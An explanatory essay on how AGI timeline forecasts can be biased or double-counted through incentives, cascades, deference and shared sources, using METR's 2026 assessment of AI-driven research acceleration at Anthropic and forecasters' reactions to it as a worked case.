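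Errors like these can make a timeline too early if the forecaster uses current speedups to predict when AI will take over AI research. Kokotajlo's simple calculation in August 2026 assumed that AI had already doubled programmers' speed. If the true speed was only 1.4 times the original, the gain over the original speed would have to grow from 0.4 to 19 instead of from 1 to 19, which takes 5.6 doublings instead of 4.2. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive about seven months later. Exaggerating the current speedup therefore shifts this kind of forecast by months rather than decades, provided the estimate of the gain's growth rate is right.

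### Money, attention and reputation

The head of an AI company has reasons to predict that AI will be powerful soon. Investors pay more for a share of something they think is about to transform the economy, and talented people want to work on it. Predicting an early date also attracts attention immediately, and it may be years before anyone can tell whether the prediction was right.

It is much harder to show that these rewards change what leaders predict. *Introducing LEAP* collects their statements from 2025. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might take five to ten years. All three compete for staff and computing power, yet their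 dates differ by years, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Leaders may also expect advanced AI sooner than other experts do because founding an AI company takes unusual faith in AI, or because they know about unreleased models.

Economists have studied how concern for reputation distorts forecasts in general. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their own information. It assumes that able managers tend to receive similar information, so agreeing with a colleague makes a manager look able. If both turn out wrong, each can blame bad luck. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers can benefit from copying even without this assumption.

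Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse forecasters whose audience judges their talent by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Suppose most people expect AGI in 15 years, but a forecaster's own research points to five. Giving both equal weight, the forecaster expects ten. An audience that takes the published forecast as honest will infer what the forecaster's research showed and later compare that with the outcome. Because the forecaster expects the outcome to be near ten years, they want the audience to infer that their research pointed to ten. Someone with that research would honestly forecast 12.5, so the forecaster publishes 12.5 instead of ten.

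A forecaster who does this shifts their forecast towards the common view. This works only while the audience takes forecasts at face value. Once the audience expects the shift, the theory predicts forecasts that are vague rather than consistently shifted in one direction.

Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that forecasters will do the opposite, exaggerating their differences from the crowd, in a contest that only the most accurate can win. If nine people have chosen 2040, which has a 30% chance of being the closest date, and tied forecasters split the prize, a tenth person who chooses 2040 can expect 3% of it. Someone who alone chooses 2030, which has a 10% chance, can expect 10%.

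Neither theory implies that forecasts should be too early. Forecasters who copy each other move towards the usual date, whatever it is, while forecasters in a contest move away from it, some earlier and some later. Early dates become more common only if the audience prefers them, for example because journalists quote the most dramatic forecast.

The evidence for these theories comes from other fields. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) draws heavily on research about financial analysts, who soon learn whether they were right. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) reports a laboratory test of the reputational theory. People reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, though some of their behaviour didn't fit. If that result carries over to AGI, where uncertainty is enormous, the pressure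 to copy should be fairly weak. But an audience can't yet check forecasts of AGI against the outcome, so both theories apply more naturally to yearly forecasts of test scores.

### What pushes forecasts later

Concern for reputation can also make forecasts too late. In the example above, the forecaster published 12.5 years instead of ten because the common view was later than the evidence suggested. Forecasters may also favor slow progress because predicting it looks sober even if it turns out to be wrong, whereas predicting a revolution risks making them look gullible. This explanation is plausible, especially for academics and professional forecasters, but nobody has measured the effect. It also can't explain all late forecasts, because people have underestimated AI in surveys where they had little reason to fear ridicule.

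Another cause is reliance on base rates, meaning how often similar things happened in the past. Some LEAP panellists cited the historical rate of Millennium Prize solutions, which implies about an 8% chance of one in any two years. The experts' forecast for AI by 2027 was similar, at 10%, though they may not have started from the base rate. Superforecasters in particular have built their records on questions where the past is usually a good guide, but it is a poor guide when something new, such as AI, starts solving the problems.

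People may also expect steady growth when progress is exponential, the mistake Todd blamed for some of his own low forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) asserts that people generally do this and suggests that they do it with AI too, but it doesn't test AI forecasters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that an exponential curve fitted METR's time horizons very well and a straight line fitted poorly.

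At least one recent underestimate probably came from assuming exponential growth at an outdated rate rather than from failing to understand exponentials. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. That is almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would give. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours.

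Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by extending an exponential curve after growth has begun to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that this was already a danger (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the point of fastest growth had passed. A simple S-curve that has passed this point is more than halfway to its ceiling, so it can't double again, but METR's best 80% time horizon had doubled by May.

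## How can a forecast spread through a group without new evidence?

Forecasters can come to agree by copying one another, averaging their views or relying on the same source, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. Each of these may be sensible. For example, someone who knows little about computer chips has good reason to move their forecast towards a chip engineer's. But the revised forecast then reflects the engineer's evidence, and anyone who treats the two forecasts as independent counts that evidence twice.

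Economists and network scientists have modelled how opinions spread through a group without new evidence, mostly using examples such as restaurants, crops and guessing games. In most of these models, a group can settle on a forecast that is too late as easily as one that is too early. The exception is models in which people repeat some forecasts more often than others. These models don't measure how strongly any of this affects AI forecasters.

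### Following the people who spoke first

An information cascade is a sequence in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow earlier speakers. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built a simple model of one in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the model, people decide whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, but it works equally well for a yes-or-no question about AI.

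Suppose forecasters must predict whether AI will reach some milestone before 2035, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They answer one at a time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

The first forecaster's evidence points to "yes", so they say "yes". If the second forecaster's evidence points to "no", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second forecaster tosses a coin. Suppose both have said "yes" and the third forecaster's evidence points to "no". The first "yes" certainly came from evidence, and the second probably did, though it may have come from the coin. Combined with the third forecaster's own evidence, these answers give a 53% chance that "yes" is right, so the third forecaster says "yes" too. The fourth learns nothing from this answer, because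 the third would have given it whatever their evidence was. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and the same is true of everyone after them.

The first two forecasters both give the right answer 48% of the time, both give the wrong one 28% of the time, and disagree the other 24%. After a disagreement, the third forecaster is in the same position as the first. Eventually two in a row agree, which starts a cascade. The chance that they agree on the wrong answer is 28 ÷ (28 + 48), or about 37%, only slightly below the 40% chance that one person working alone would be wrong. Adding more people doesn't help, because a cascade has almost certainly begun by the tenth. If 100 forecasters had instead pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

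A group can be wrong more often when its first forecaster is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first forecaster's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, each later forecaster does best to follow the first, whatever their own evidence, so the group is wrong 39% of the time. If the first forecaster's evidence is right only 59% of the time, the second relies on their own evidence, which gives later forecasters more information, and the group is wrong about 34% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed person usually goes first, because they gain least by waiting to see what others do.

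*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first person's, which leaves the original 51%, so they choose A as well. The third person learns nothing from that choice, and all 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed their own evidence and gone to B, everyone after them would have done the same. By making the best choice for themselves, the second person deprived the other 98 of useful information. A cascade like this hides each person's independent impression, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think.

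The cascade model depends on people giving coarse answers, such as yes or no. If they give probabilities instead, and the first forecaster says 60% and a second with opposite evidence says 50%, the third can work out what both knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. Banerjee's main model produces herds even with a continuous range, but people in it gain nothing from a near miss. AI timelines are usually dates or probabilities, so strict cascades are probably less common in timelines than in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to change careers because of AI.

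Cascades are also fragile, because even after a thousand people have said "yes", the group may know only what the first two revealed. A piece of public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence is enough to make the next person use their own evidence again. When each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, the model's cascades end up correct 81% of the time. This rises to 98% if about ten pieces of public evidence appear for every thousand people. A sudden change in a group's forecasts may therefore reflect how little evidence supported the old consensus more than how strong the new evidence is.

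Cascades are hard to identify outside the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the possible example of a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The growers may have copied one another at first. But the new corn yielded three times as much as the old, and they gave it up after deciding that it tasted worse, so they may just have been acting on what they learned about the corn.

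### Averaging with people who have already averaged

Most forecasters talk to the same people repeatedly, rather than speaking once in a fixed order, and move part of the way towards what they hear. Moving towards someone's forecast because of who holds it is called deference. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled these repeated conversations as rounds of averaging. In each round, each person takes a weighted average of their own view and their contacts' views, and the weights stay the same from round to round.

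An example with three people shows how one person's error can come to dominate a group's forecast. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2040. A well-known forecaster expects it in 2030, and two colleagues expect it in 2044 and 2046, so the average of their forecasts is correct. The colleagues don't talk to each other, but both talk to the well-known forecaster. In each round of discussion, each colleague averages their own date with the well-known forecaster's, while the well-known forecaster gives 80% weight to their own date and 10% to each colleague's.

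| Round | Well-known forecaster | Colleague A | Colleague B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030 | 2044 | 2046 |
| 1 | 2033.0 | 2037.0 | 2038.0 |
| 2 | 2033.9 | 2035.0 | 2035.5 |
| 3 | 2034.2 | 2034.5 | 2034.7 |
| Eventually | 2034.3 | 2034.3 | 2034.3 |

After three rounds, the forecasts are within about half a year of each other but nearly six years too early. The well-known forecaster's first guess makes up five-sevenths of the final answer, and each colleague's makes up one-seventh. Even if all three gave equal weight to everyone they heard, including themselves, being better connected would give the well-known forecaster a three-sevenths share, and the group would settle on a date 1.4 years too early.

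The first round of averaging can be rational, because each person hears something new. The mistake is to treat what they hear in later rounds as new too. When colleague A hears "2033" after the first round, most of that figure comes from the 2030 forecast they have already taken into account, and a tenth comes from their own original forecast. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for such repetition persuasion bias. With this bias, people's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

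Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed when a large group that averages in this way will find the truth. They assume that people's first guesses have independent errors and are right on average. The group gets arbitrarily close to the truth as it grows, but only if its most influential member's share of the total influence shrinks towards zero.

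In the simplest case, contacts listen to each other and each person gives all their contacts equal weight. A person's influence is then proportional to their number of contacts. Suppose one person is in contact with everyone in a group of about a thousand, and everyone else has ten other contacts. The central person then has one-twelfth of the total influence, about 90 times as much as anyone else. If the central person's forecast is 12 years too early and everyone else's errors cancel out, the group's forecast ends up a year too early. The group's error would be the same if the group were ten times larger, as long as the central person stayed in contact with everyone. A small set of people whom everyone listens to can have the same effect, even if no single member stands out. Golub and Jackson point out that how quickly a group reaches agreement is unrelated to whether it agrees on the truth.

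*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) gives a formula for the change in a group's average forecast. (This is Joshua Becker of University College London, not the Becker who wrote METR's study of programmers.) The change is the product of three numbers: how unequal people's influence is, how strongly influence correlates with their first forecasts, and how widely those forecasts vary. For the three forecasters above, this is 0.81 × (−0.99) × 7.1 years, or −5.7 years. The correlation is negative because the most influential person gave the earliest date. The average would have moved later if that person had given the latest date, and would not have changed if influence had been unrelated to people's dates.

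Averaging can even make most people's dates later, because a few forecasts tend to be much later than the rest. If nine people expect AGI in 2035 and one expects it in 2085, and all ten have equal influence, they will settle on 2040, five years later than nine of them first thought.

### When a hundred forecasts are worth two

Averaging many forecasts helps because some are too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove errors that come from a shared source, such as a flawed chart that a hundred people all based their timelines on.

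The effective number of forecasts measures how much this matters. Suppose that there are n forecasters, each with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of k independent forecasts has an error variance of σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

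With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or just under 2.

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasts are worth | 100 are worth | 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between their errors, no matter how many people make forecasts. The correlation is 0.5 if half the variance of each person's error comes from a source everyone shares and the other half is independent. If individual forecasts are typically off by ten years, the average of a hundred independent forecasts would typically be off by one year. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would typically be off by about seven years.

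People double count when they treat forecasts that rest on one source as separate pieces of evidence, and this makes them too confident. Suppose a report claims that AI will reach a milestone by 2030, and reports of this kind are right 60% of the time. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 60%. If they read five articles that repeat the report and treat each as an independent finding, they will move to 88%. Five articles based on one sceptical report would likewise make the reader too sure that AI won't reach the milestone by then.

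The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated. If a hundred forecasters work in ten equal teams, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each team and none between teams, their forecasts are worth about 18 independent ones instead of two. A second team that works from different evidence can therefore add more than many new members of the first. The formula also doesn't account for a constant bias. If forecasts tend to be five years too early, averaging more of them will not remove that error. Two forecasters can also agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

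### Striking forecasts travel further

A listener can get a skewed picture even if every speaker is sincere, because people choose what to repeat. A forecast that AI will transform the world in three years makes a better story than a forecast that it will take forty. The economist David Hirshleifer, who helped develop the cascade model, later introduced the term "social transmission bias" for systematic shifts in ideas as they pass from person to person.

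The effect compounds with each retelling. Suppose equal numbers of early and late forecasts are in circulation, and people pass on 60% of the early ones they hear but only 30% of the late ones. Early forecasts will outnumber late ones by two to one after one retelling, four to one after two, and eight to one after three. At that point, 89% of the forecasts that reach a listener are early, even though nobody has lied, exaggerated or changed their mind. A listener who takes these forecasts as typical and moves towards their average will expect AI sooner than the forecasters do as a group.

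Selective repetition adds to the selection that occurs when people who expect AI soon are keener to publish a date. It is the one mechanism here that can push a whole group in a particular direction even when the first forecasts are unbiased and early forecasters are no more influential than late ones. The direction depends on what people find worth repeating. Novelty can favour late dates as well as early ones, and a community of sceptics may mostly pass on stories about failed predictions. The model predicts a shift towards early dates only where people repeat early dates more often, which has to be measured.

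### What happened in the laboratory

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested social influence by letting people see one another's guesses about facts. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, students saw their group's average answer for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

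When students saw other people's answers, their guesses became much more alike, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up about one place closer to the edge of the group's 12 ranked answers than it did when students didn't see other answers. Someone consulting the group would therefore have seen a narrow range of answers that was less likely to have the truth near its middle. The students also became more confident. Nobody had argued with them or pressured them to conform, and they had no financial reason to agree.

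Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They recruited 1,360 people online and showed them pictures, asking for example how many sweets were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Most participants were in networks of 40. They guessed alone, saw the average guess of their contacts, revised their answer, and then did so once more. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in centralised ones a randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. A control group revised its guesses without seeing anyone's answers. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a thesis that includes the experiment, gives these results:

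| Change from first to last guess | Control | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of guesses | −3% | −43% | −42% |
| Error of the group's average | No significant change | −10% | No reliable change |

The guesses converged by almost the same amount in both kinds of network, but the group's average reliably improved only in the decentralised ones. In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's first guess. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that guess pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. DeGroot's model predicts roughly this pattern.

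The decentralised groups improved because people whose first guesses were more accurate tended to revise them less, so the others' guesses moved towards theirs. The groups in which this tendency was strongest improved the most.

The shape of the network can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no such improvement, because nobody in their groups had a privileged position. Pilgrim and Becker class those groups as decentralised too. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small. Its groups had 12 members instead of 40, and in simulations based on its data, a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. The group's error did fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that social influence doesn't help, but good evidence that people can converge and grow more confident without the group becoming much more accurate.

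The spread of first guesses probably matters too. A few students in Zurich guessed the number of murders wildly high, so the average first guess was 838, although the true figure was 198 and half the students guessed 170 or less. An average like that can pull low guesses up towards the truth or far past it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and concluded that the result depends on how the first guesses are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

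Members of a group usually become more accurate after sharing their forecasts, even when the group's average doesn't improve. Suppose the truth is 2040 and two forecasters say 2030 and 2046. Their average is 2038, and they are wrong by ten and six years. If they talk and both settle on 2038, the average stays the same, but each is now wrong by only two years. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six experiments and found that guesses became more alike in 90% of 2,236 trials. People who revised their guesses were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when the group's average got worse. The exception was centralised networks whose average got worse, where revising was about as likely to hurt as to help. People who had guessed accurately on other questions also benefited.

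Talking to others therefore usually improves a forecaster's own forecast, but it makes the group less useful to outsiders. Before the two forecasters talked, an outsider could see that they disagreed by 16 years and that the truth might lie somewhere in between. Afterwards, the outsider sees two forecasts of 2038 and may take the second as confirmation of the first.

These experiments may also make groups that forecast AGI seem more reliable than they are. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar has some sense of how good their guess is, and the better guessers in Becker's experiment changed their guesses less. People who forecast AGI have never seen how such a forecast turned out, so the most stubborn among them may be no more accurate than the rest. If so, decentralised groups would lose the benefit they got from their stubborn members. The group would still converge on a date, but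 it might be too early or too late.

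## How far do AI forecasters rely on the same sources?

Many AI forecasters rely on the same few people and reports, but nobody knows how much of their agreement this explains. No study has mapped who influences whom in the field, and the closest is a 2022 survey of 91 people. The influence of a single source is easier to trace, and two that many forecasters used pushed forecasts in opposite directions. A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median date of about 2050, while METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic led several well-known forecasters to move their dates earlier.

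### The same ten people?

By 2022, people worried about AI risk often asked one another for their timelines but rarely explained how they had reached them. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction had formed their own view, and guessed that everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten people. If that guess was roughly right, people who heard the same date from many friends and treated each as independent evidence were double counting.

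A reader, Evan Gaensbauer, once tried to trace such a chain of sources. In 2018 more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI was about to pass some threshold, because smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those smart people had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so all these opinions apparently came from one person. Hassabis was right, though, and AI passed the threshold about a year later.

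People may defer without noticing. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears a technical argument for an early date may think they are weighing it when they are trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller added that people can also move their views away from those of someone they distrust. If an outsider such as Gary Marcus argues that AGI is far away, a group that distrusts him may become more confident that it is near.

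Clarke then asked readers of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that the most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Cotra, each mentioned at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each mentioned roughly twice as often as any remaining name, or more. Giving extra points for first choices barely changed the results.

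The leading forecasters aren't fully independent of one another either. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra's report in one cluster, named after the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

The survey gives Clarke's suspicion some support, since the same five people kept coming up. But Clarke had expected less variety and fewer people relying on their own view. A commenter suspected that some respondents claimed an independent view because it sounds better than admitting to a borrowed one. Some of the people named less often probably defer to those named more often, which the survey couldn't detect. Anyone could take part, and respondents didn't say how much weight they gave each person they named. The answers date from the month before ChatGPT came out, so the names may have changed a good deal since.

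### Has deference made dates later?

Kokotajlo has argued that copying made forecast dates in his own community later, whereas critics of early dates usually assume that it makes them earlier. In an online discussion, another participant objected to his calling 20 years a "long" timeline, because this implied a consensus that almost nobody had defended in public, and warned of information cascades. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a big problem, but thought they were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were.

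His evidence was an informal poll. In a post about what developers could build with a trillion times as much computing power, he had asked readers for two forecasts, one from their own reasoning and one that took other people's views into account. The forecasts from their own reasoning were notably earlier. He also said that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet, because they feared their reasons could be dangerous to publish, and that the public found early dates crazier than late ones.

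Comparing each person's own forecast with the one they give after deferring to others is a good test, because the gap shows which way deference moved them. But Kokotajlo called his poll weak evidence. It reached only readers of his post, which may have made their own forecasts earlier than usual. A later date after deference also doesn't show that a cascade took place, because someone who expects AGI in ten years and learns that most researchers expect it in 40 has a good reason to choose a later date.

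A commenter on Forethought's essay about broad timelines similarly found that deferring to others made their median somewhat later but also raised their probability that AI would arrive very soon, because it widened the whole range. The commenter usually publishes numbers closer to their independent view, so that people who rely on those numbers aren't indirectly copying other forecasters.

Clarke and Kokotajlo could both be right. If many people defer to someone whose forecast date is later than their own, their dates will move later. In 2022, they most often named Cotra as the person they deferred to.

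### The report behind many forecasts of 2050

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra's report *Biological Anchors* forecast the arrival of AGI by estimating how much computation it would take to train something like the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation, so Cotra counted expected algorithmic progress as additional computing power. The combined total is known as effective compute. The median forecast for AGI was 2050.

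Changes to either input can move the date by years. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every two years. If the true requirement is a thousand times lower than the estimate, the forecast date is six years too late. If effective compute grows twice as fast as expected, a 30-year wait becomes 15 years.

Critics thought the report's computing requirement was too high. One argued in an online discussion that the same method would have greatly overestimated the computation AI needed to match primate vision. A defender of the report, who considered it the best public model by many measures, also thought the requirement was too high by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

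Nobody can judge how accurate the forecast date is until AGI arrives. The date looks very late compared with the 2027 forecasts some people now make, but not compared with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who used a different definition of AGI.

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, reused Cotra's method of estimating the computation that AGI requires. They then added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which made timelines shorter. Because all three models share a method for estimating the computation requirement, counting them as separate estimates of it would be double counting.

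Forecasters who use the same model can still arrive at different dates. Clarke imagined someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030. That forecast would depend on Cotra's assumptions about what matters, but not on Cotra's view of when AGI will arrive. Nobody has counted how many forecasters did this and how many adopted Cotra's date of 2050.

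### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

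The main public evidence is a set of test scores, which Anthropic combines into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

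METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Full access wouldn't have settled everything, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

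Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of its reasons: people had answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

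AI can speed up individual workers much more than it speeds up a company's overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an earlier estimate that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work of developing better algorithms, which also requires computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

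### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's report and named that report as its biggest single source. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times the historical rate. If causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7. On this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

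They had not expected this. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They weren't sure why their model had been wrong.

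Their new forecast drew on several methods, including these:

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate of AI's effect | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the capability index | Index scores and, in one version, staff reports | July or December 2027 |
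| Extending the share of research that AI does | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending gains in staff productivity | Staff reports | Mid-2028 |

The five methods give dates that are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent. If Anthropic's progress has sped up less than METR thinks, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

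That figure would have surprised people much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt admitted he had been seriously wrong and said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

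Toby Ord was less convinced, because Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he calculated that the scores had risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This matches the figure that includes other companies' models, but for a different reason. Shlegeris replied that METR hadn't relied mainly on the scores, which were the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Anyone who prefers 2 to 1.4 because of that evidence is deferring to METR, sensibly or not, since they can't examine it.

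### Was it news?

thezvi, however, made only minor revisions and argued that anyone who made major ones must have misjudged the evidence before. Six weeks earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The estimate in a later document for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7.

In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, several standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and doubling each researcher's output would in any case less than double the pace of overall progress.

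Epoch AI found a speed-up in public test scores in April and attributed it to reasoning models. This was partly a different event from the one METR measured. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes part of that earlier speed-up.

METR also had scores for unreleased models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-time jump, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models' scores made that conclusion much harder to defend. So the report did contain new information, though less for people who had followed Anthropic closely.

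### A shared update or double counting?

If a report contains strong new evidence, every forecaster who reads it should revise their forecast. But someone who has already read the report makes a mistake if they treat all those revisions as further evidence.

Asking what each forecaster knew before the report, and what they added to it, helps tell the two apart. Suppose public evidence justifies moving a timeline from 2036 to 2032, and a new report justifies moving it one more year, to 2031. A forecaster who had ignored the public evidence reads the report, catches up on both, and moves five years. Another who had kept up moves one year. Both now say 2031, which the evidence justifies. But if a third forecaster, already at 2032, sees the five-year revision and copies its size, they will end up at 2027, four years too early.

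On this test, thezvi's small revision doesn't count against METR's finding, because thezvi had already expected much of it. Greenblatt's large revision shows how much the result surprised someone who had thought hard about the question, but it isn't a second measurement. The economist Karthik Tadepalli added more by using public data to examine the worry that Anthropic's progress looks less impressive beside its competitors'. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Ord added a reason to think the published scores exaggerate the change. The AI Futures Project mainly worked out what METR's figure would imply if it were true, which is useful but can't make the figure more likely to be true.

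Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which supplied the code counts that Kwa used, the earlier estimates that thezvi cites, the graph of automated research and the data that METR studied. Benjamin Todd used the same graph to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's therefore support each other less than their similar dates suggest.

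METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI progress had accelerated, although a company about to sell shares might have been expected to exaggerate. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, only just below that limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in a stock market filing that it had crossed its own line of two years' progress in one.

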